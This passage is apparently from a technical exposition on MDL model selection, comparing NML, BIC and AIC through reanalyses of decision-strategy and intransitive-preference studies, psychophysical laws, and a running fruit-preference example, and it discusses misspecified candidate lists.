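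Each strategy came with two error models, one with an error rate of at most 3% and the other at most 20%. Four more candidates were mixtures, in which a person switches between two or three of the strategies and never makes an error. That gave ten candidates.

Two of the mixtures closely resemble the fruit families. Someone who mixes Take The Best and Dawes's rule picks the first option with the same probability in both pairs, as the one-weight agent does with apples in the morning and evening. A mixture of all three strategies allows two different probabilities, as the two-weight family does, except that the probability for the first pair can't exceed the probability for the second.

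NML and BIC selected the same candidate for 19 of the 25 simulated people. For three of the other six, NML selected the mixture of all three strategies and BIC selected a candidate with one parameter. Davis-Stober and Brown explain that BIC penalizes the larger mixture as if its two probabilities could take any pair of values, although they cover only half of the possible pairs.

In the remaining three cases, BIC produced a tie. For example, one simulated person departed from Take The Best in 9 of 60 choices. This could reflect a 15% error rate or a mixture that uses Dawes's rule 15% of the time. Both models have one parameter and give the record the same probability, so their BIC scores are equal. NML selects the error model because an error rate capped at 20% can fit fewer records than a mixture whose share can be anything from 0 to 1.

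### Recalculating the complexity terms

Davis-Stober and Brown define their complexity term as the NML sum C, but the values they print, about 0.56 for both error models, don't match this definition. The sum can't be below 1, because the probabilities under any single member of the family add up to 1 and the best-fit probabilities are at least as large.

Recalculating the sums for 60 choices gives the following:

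| Candidate | Printed value | Sum by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy, errors up to 3% | 0.56 | 1.91 |
| One strategy, errors up to 20% | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| Franklin's rule mixed with one other strategy | 2.0 | 7.55 |
| Take The Best mixed with Dawes's rule | 2.0 | 10.39 |
| All three strategies mixed | 3.05 | 33.7 |

In the first row's sum, the record without errors contributes 1, the records with one error contribute 0.37 in total, and those with two or more contribute 0.54.

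The printed values probably leave out the number of records that share the same totals. There is one record with no errors, but 60 with one error and 1,770 with two. If the calculation counts each pair of totals only once and doesn't let the error rate fall below 1%, it gives 0.56 for both caps, with a difference in the fifth decimal place, which is what Davis-Stober and Brown report. Without the error-rate limit, the same omission gives about 2.03 and 3.07 for the mixtures, close to the printed values.

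Their NML scores are natural logarithms of probabilities. Correcting the sums lowers the scores by 1.2 to 2.4 nats, with the largest reduction for the mixture of all three strategies. As a result, NML changes its selection for three of the 25 people, each time to the candidate that BIC selected. The two criteria then agree on 22 people, and the other three are the ties.

One of the three people picked the first option in 19 of 30 choices for one pair and 23 of 30 for the other. The three-strategy mixture fits this record 0.64 nats better than the mixture of Take The Best and Dawes's rule. With the printed sums, its extra penalty is about 0.4 nats, so NML selected it. The extra penalty is 1.18 nats when calculated from the definition and 2.05 under BIC, both more than the gain in fit. BIC penalizes the larger mixture more heavily than NML, as Davis-Stober and Brown argue, but on these 25 records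 the difference changes the selection only by breaking ties.

### Tversky's gambles

Davis-Stober and Brown also reanalysed an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Tversky tested whether people's preferences can be intransitive, meaning that someone prefers a to b and b to c but c to a. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. From 18 people, he picked eight who tended to choose intransitively, and each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. He concluded that six of the eight were intransitive.

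The reanalysis compared seven models. Six of them combined one of three strategies with one of the two error models. The strategies were choosing by the probability of winning, choosing by the payoff, and an intransitive rule that uses payoff when two probabilities are close and probability when they are far apart. The seventh model was a mixture of the first two strategies, which are transitive. NML selected the intransitive rule with errors for two people and the mixture for six.

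Earlier Bayesian analyses of the same choices had supported Tversky. Davis-Stober and Brown suggest that the difference may come from the mixtures, which those analyses didn't consider. If so, the list of candidates affected the conclusion more than the choice between NML and a Bayesian method.

The complexity terms are doubtful here too. Davis-Stober and Brown estimated them from 10,000 random draws, although they could have calculated them exactly. Only the number of errors in 200 choices matters for these candidates, so the exact sum has just 201 terms. Their reported scores also fail a consistency check. Choosing by probability and choosing by payoff give opposite predictions for every pair, so a person's errors under the two strategies add up to 200. Lowering the error cap from 20% to 3% should therefore reduce the two strategies' combined score by at least 339 nats, whatever the person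 chose, but the reported reductions range from 265 to 295 nats.

Errors of this size could change some of the classifications. The third person's best candidate leads the next by only 3.3 nats, and the other leads range from 6 to 32 nats. The two-to-six split is therefore weak evidence about the eight people until someone recalculates it with exact sums.

### Equal numbers of parameters

BIC is least informative when two families have the same number of parameters, because its penalties then cancel and it selects whichever family fits better. Grünwald illustrates the problem with a simulation that Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt published in 2000. They compared two laws for how the strength of a sensation y, such as brightness, depends on a physical quantity x, such as light intensity:

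Stevens: y = a·x^b + noise

Fechner: y = a·ln(x + b) + noise.

Fechner's law and Stevens's law both have two parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally and selects whichever fits better. The simulation generated many samples of four observations from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples, so BIC would have selected the wrong law in those cases. Stevens's law can follow more of the patterns that noise produces because it can bend upwards or downwards depending on b, while Fechner's can only bend downwards. The Fisher-information term in the approximation to NML penalizes Stevens's law more, by 3.804 with the parameter ranges in the simulation.

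A larger sample makes such reversals rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* simulated judgments about whether two durations were the same, using one model based on duration and another based on its logarithm. With 1,000 trials, the model that had not generated the data still fitted better in some cases, though fewer than 6%.

The same problem arises when a family restricts the order of its parameters. Hilbig and Moshagen (2014), in *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*, simulated people who chose between two options by adding up the cues for each, weighted by reliability. If δ is the difference between the two sums, they picked option A with probability

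P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4δ)).

This is the softmax rule from the fruit example with w = 4δ. An older classification method assumes a single error rate for all questions and selects a strategy with BIC. It detected the weighted strategy in fewer than 30% of 1,000 simulated people and left 67% unclassified, because under softmax, people err more often when the evidence is nearly balanced.

Hilbig and Moshagen's version allows a different error rate for each of three types of question, but requires the rates to rise as the evidence becomes more balanced and to stay at or below 50%. This family has three parameters, the same number as a family with unrestricted rates, but it covers only 1/48 of the cube of possible values. The ordered family can't fit better than the unrestricted one, and BIC penalizes both equally, so the ordered family can never get a better BIC score. Hilbig and Moshagen replaced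 BIC with an approximation to NML, and their method identified the correct strategy for 97.4% of simulated people across four strategies.

They also tested 79 people, who made 96 choices each. The older method failed to classify more than a third of them, and the new one failed to classify three. The new method changed both the error model and the selection criterion, so this comparison can't show how much the code contributed. The approximation also needs at least 27 choices per type of question. With fewer, it can assign the lower complexity to the more flexible family, as it did for Navarro's forgetting models.

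### Comparing the saving with the penalties

A user can test whether the code decides their result without redoing the whole comparison for each code. Let S be the number of bits that the larger family saves at its best fit. Each code adds Δ extra bits for the larger family and selects that family when S is greater than Δ. Two codes can therefore select different families only if S lies between their values of Δ.

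In the fruit example, S is 3.20 bits. The extra bits for the second weight, calculated from the invented record, are:

| Code | Extra bits, Δ | Selected family |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, uniform prior on P(apple) | 1.76 | Two weights |
| Mixture, Jeffreys prior | 2.02 | Two weights |
| NML | 2.20 | Two weights |
| (1/2) log2 40 per weight | 2.66 | Two weights |
| Mixture, uniform prior on w from −8 to 8 | 2.92 | Two weights |
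| Mixture, normal prior on w with standard deviation 10 | 3.60 | One weight |
| 32 bits per weight | 32.00 | One weight |

With the same values of Δ, all seven codes would have selected one weight if S had been 1.5 bits and two weights if it had been 35 bits. The actual saving lies between 2.92 and 3.60 bits, so the result depends on whether the user considers the last two codes reasonable.

For NML and for the formula with (1/2) log2 n, Δ is the same for every record of a given length. For a mixture or a grid, Δ also depends on the record's contents, because the prior may favour the observed weights and rounding may lose more bits in one family than in the other. The user therefore has to calculate Δ for a mixture or grid at the observed record.

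Sometimes Δ is zero under every code, for example when two goals share an error rate and its code. The parameter code then can't affect the choice. With three or more families, the user has to compare every pair.

The user should settle on the codes before calculating S, since a wide enough prior can cancel any saving.

The test also shows how much more data is needed before both codes select the same family. If the agent keeps choosing in the same proportions, each further choice adds 0.08 bits to S. NML needs about 24 choices to select the two-weight family, so it already does so at 40, while a 32-bit code needs just over 400. Between about 24 and 400 choices, the two codes select different families for the same pattern of behaviour.

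The disagreement between NML and BIC is much smaller. Suppose an agent's true probabilities are 85% and 55%, and it makes 40 choices. By the usual large-sample approximation, NML detects the change in tastes in about 64% of such records, BIC in about 57%, and the 32-bit code in practically none. Replacing BIC with NML therefore changes the result for only a few records in a hundred here, while storing the weights at an arbitrarily chosen precision can prevent the change in tastes from being detected at all.

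### When more data brings the codes together

If the larger family is better, S eventually exceeds the logarithmic penalties of NML, BIC and any mixture with a fixed prior, so these codes all select that family.

They also agree in the long run if the smaller family is true, because S then stays small, averaging about 0.72 bits for one extra weight however long the record, while the penalties keep growing. For an agent with constant tastes, NML wrongly selects two fruit weights in about 9% of records with 40 choices and 0.7% of records with 4,000.

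The guarantee Grünwald reports, that a two-part code eventually finds the true source, doesn't help if the right weights are missing from the list. Suppose the agent picks apples in 70% of morning choices and 55% of evening choices. On a grid with four cells for P(apple), both values fall in the cell from 0.50 to 0.75, so the sender rounds both to 0.625. The two-weight message is then two bits longer than the one-weight message, even after a million choices. With the same proportions, NML selects two weights from about 185 choices onwards. A two-part code needs a grid that gets finer as the record gets longer, or it will never detect differences within a cell.

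BIC can also stay far from NML if the number of parameters grows with the data, because its formula assumes that this number stays fixed as n increases. Grünwald notes that when the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, each additional parameter adds much less than (1/2) log n to the NML complexity. A reward with a separate weight for each of the 40 fruit choices has a BIC penalty of 106 bits but an NML complexity of 40 bits. More demonstrations won't bring the two values closer if the user adds a weight for each new situation.

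Some criteria never converge to the same selection. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common alternative to BIC, adds a constant 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, per parameter. When tastes are constant, it still selects the second fruit weight in about 16% of long records. The constant penalty also tends to make AIC better at predicting future choices when the extra effect is real but small. Grünwald and Roos describe a universal code, the switch distribution, that nearly combines the strengths of AIC and BIC. It predicts with the smaller family at first and can switch to the larger one once there is enough data to estimate the extra parameters well.

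### When no candidate is true

These comparisons include only the candidates on the user's list, and one of them always has the shortest code. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, object that being the best of the candidates doesn't show that a model fits the data.

In one simulation, 1,000 people used a strategy that wasn't on the list. They picked the first option to collect three favourable cues and made random errors 10% of the time. A comparison by BIC wrongly assigned about 85% of them to one of the listed strategies, roughly half to a weighted sum of cues and half to Take The Best. The comparison also looked decisive, as the best candidate was more than three times as probable as the next in over 99% of cases.

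Moshagen and Hilbig recommend first using a standard goodness-of-fit test to check whether each candidate fits the data at all. This correctly left 95.5% of the people with the unlisted strategy unclassified. It also wrongly rejected 6% to 10% of people whose strategy was on the list, a modest loss in comparison.

The standard test doesn't work for families with order restrictions, so in 2014 Hilbig and Moshagen instead added a baseline candidate with unrestricted error rates. The baseline can fit any set of totals but has the largest penalty, so it should be selected only when every proper candidate fits badly. In another simulation where people used a strategy that wasn't on the list, the comparison without the baseline misclassified everyone. With it, 99.9% of them remained unclassified, and the method still correctly classified 96.8% of the people whose strategies were on the list.

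A baseline can only detect misfit in the features of the data that it describes. Suppose the fruit agent has constant tastes and picks apples 70% of the time, but makes a new decision only every fourth choice and repeats it in between. The two-weight family reproduces the morning and evening totals exactly, so a test on those totals can't reveal the repetition. A baseline in which each choice can depend on the previous one would reveal it.

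Repetition of this kind can also cause errors with a refined code. The 40 choices contain only ten separate decisions, so the morning and evening shares differ by chance much more often than they would under any of the fruit families. NML selects two weights for 42% of such records, compared with 9% when the choices are independent. With 4,000 choices, it still selects two weights for about 17% of repeated records, compared with 0.7% of independent ones. The Jeffreys mixture has almost the same penalties as NML, so it would fail about as often.

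Grünwald considers false candidate lists a fundamental problem for MDL, unlike failures of approximation, which better calculations can fix. If none of the candidates describes the source well, both MDL and Bayesian inference may fail to find even the best approximation among them. He cites his work with Langford, which showed that MDL can behave "quite unreasonably" in some classification problems of this kind. He finds this ironic, because Rissanen designed MDL to avoid assuming that any candidate is true.

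The code adds up the evidence for a family as if each observation had the probability that the family gives it. When the observations repeat one another or vary more than the family allows, the code counts the same evidence several times. Grünwald and Roos say that unmodified MDL and Bayesian methods can then perform worse than necessary, even if some of the false models are useful.

The most direct repair is to add the missing feature to the candidates, for example by letting the agent's previous choice affect the next one. This works if the user knows what is missing. A more general repair is to multiply the code length of the behaviour by a factor below one before adding the penalty, so that each choice counts as less than one observation. The factor θ in the search for task automata has the same form.

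In the example with repeated decisions, the right factor is 1/4, since each decision appears four times. Using it with the same NML penalties reduces the rate of wrong selections from 42% to 18% for records of 40 choices, and from 17% to 0.7% for records of 4,000. With real behaviour the user doesn't know the factor, but can estimate it by comparing how well different values predict later choices in the record. A factor that is too low makes the method miss real differences. For the original fruit record, a factor of 1/2 reduces the saving from 3.20 to 1.60 bits, below the NML penalty of 2.20, so the method selects constant tastes.
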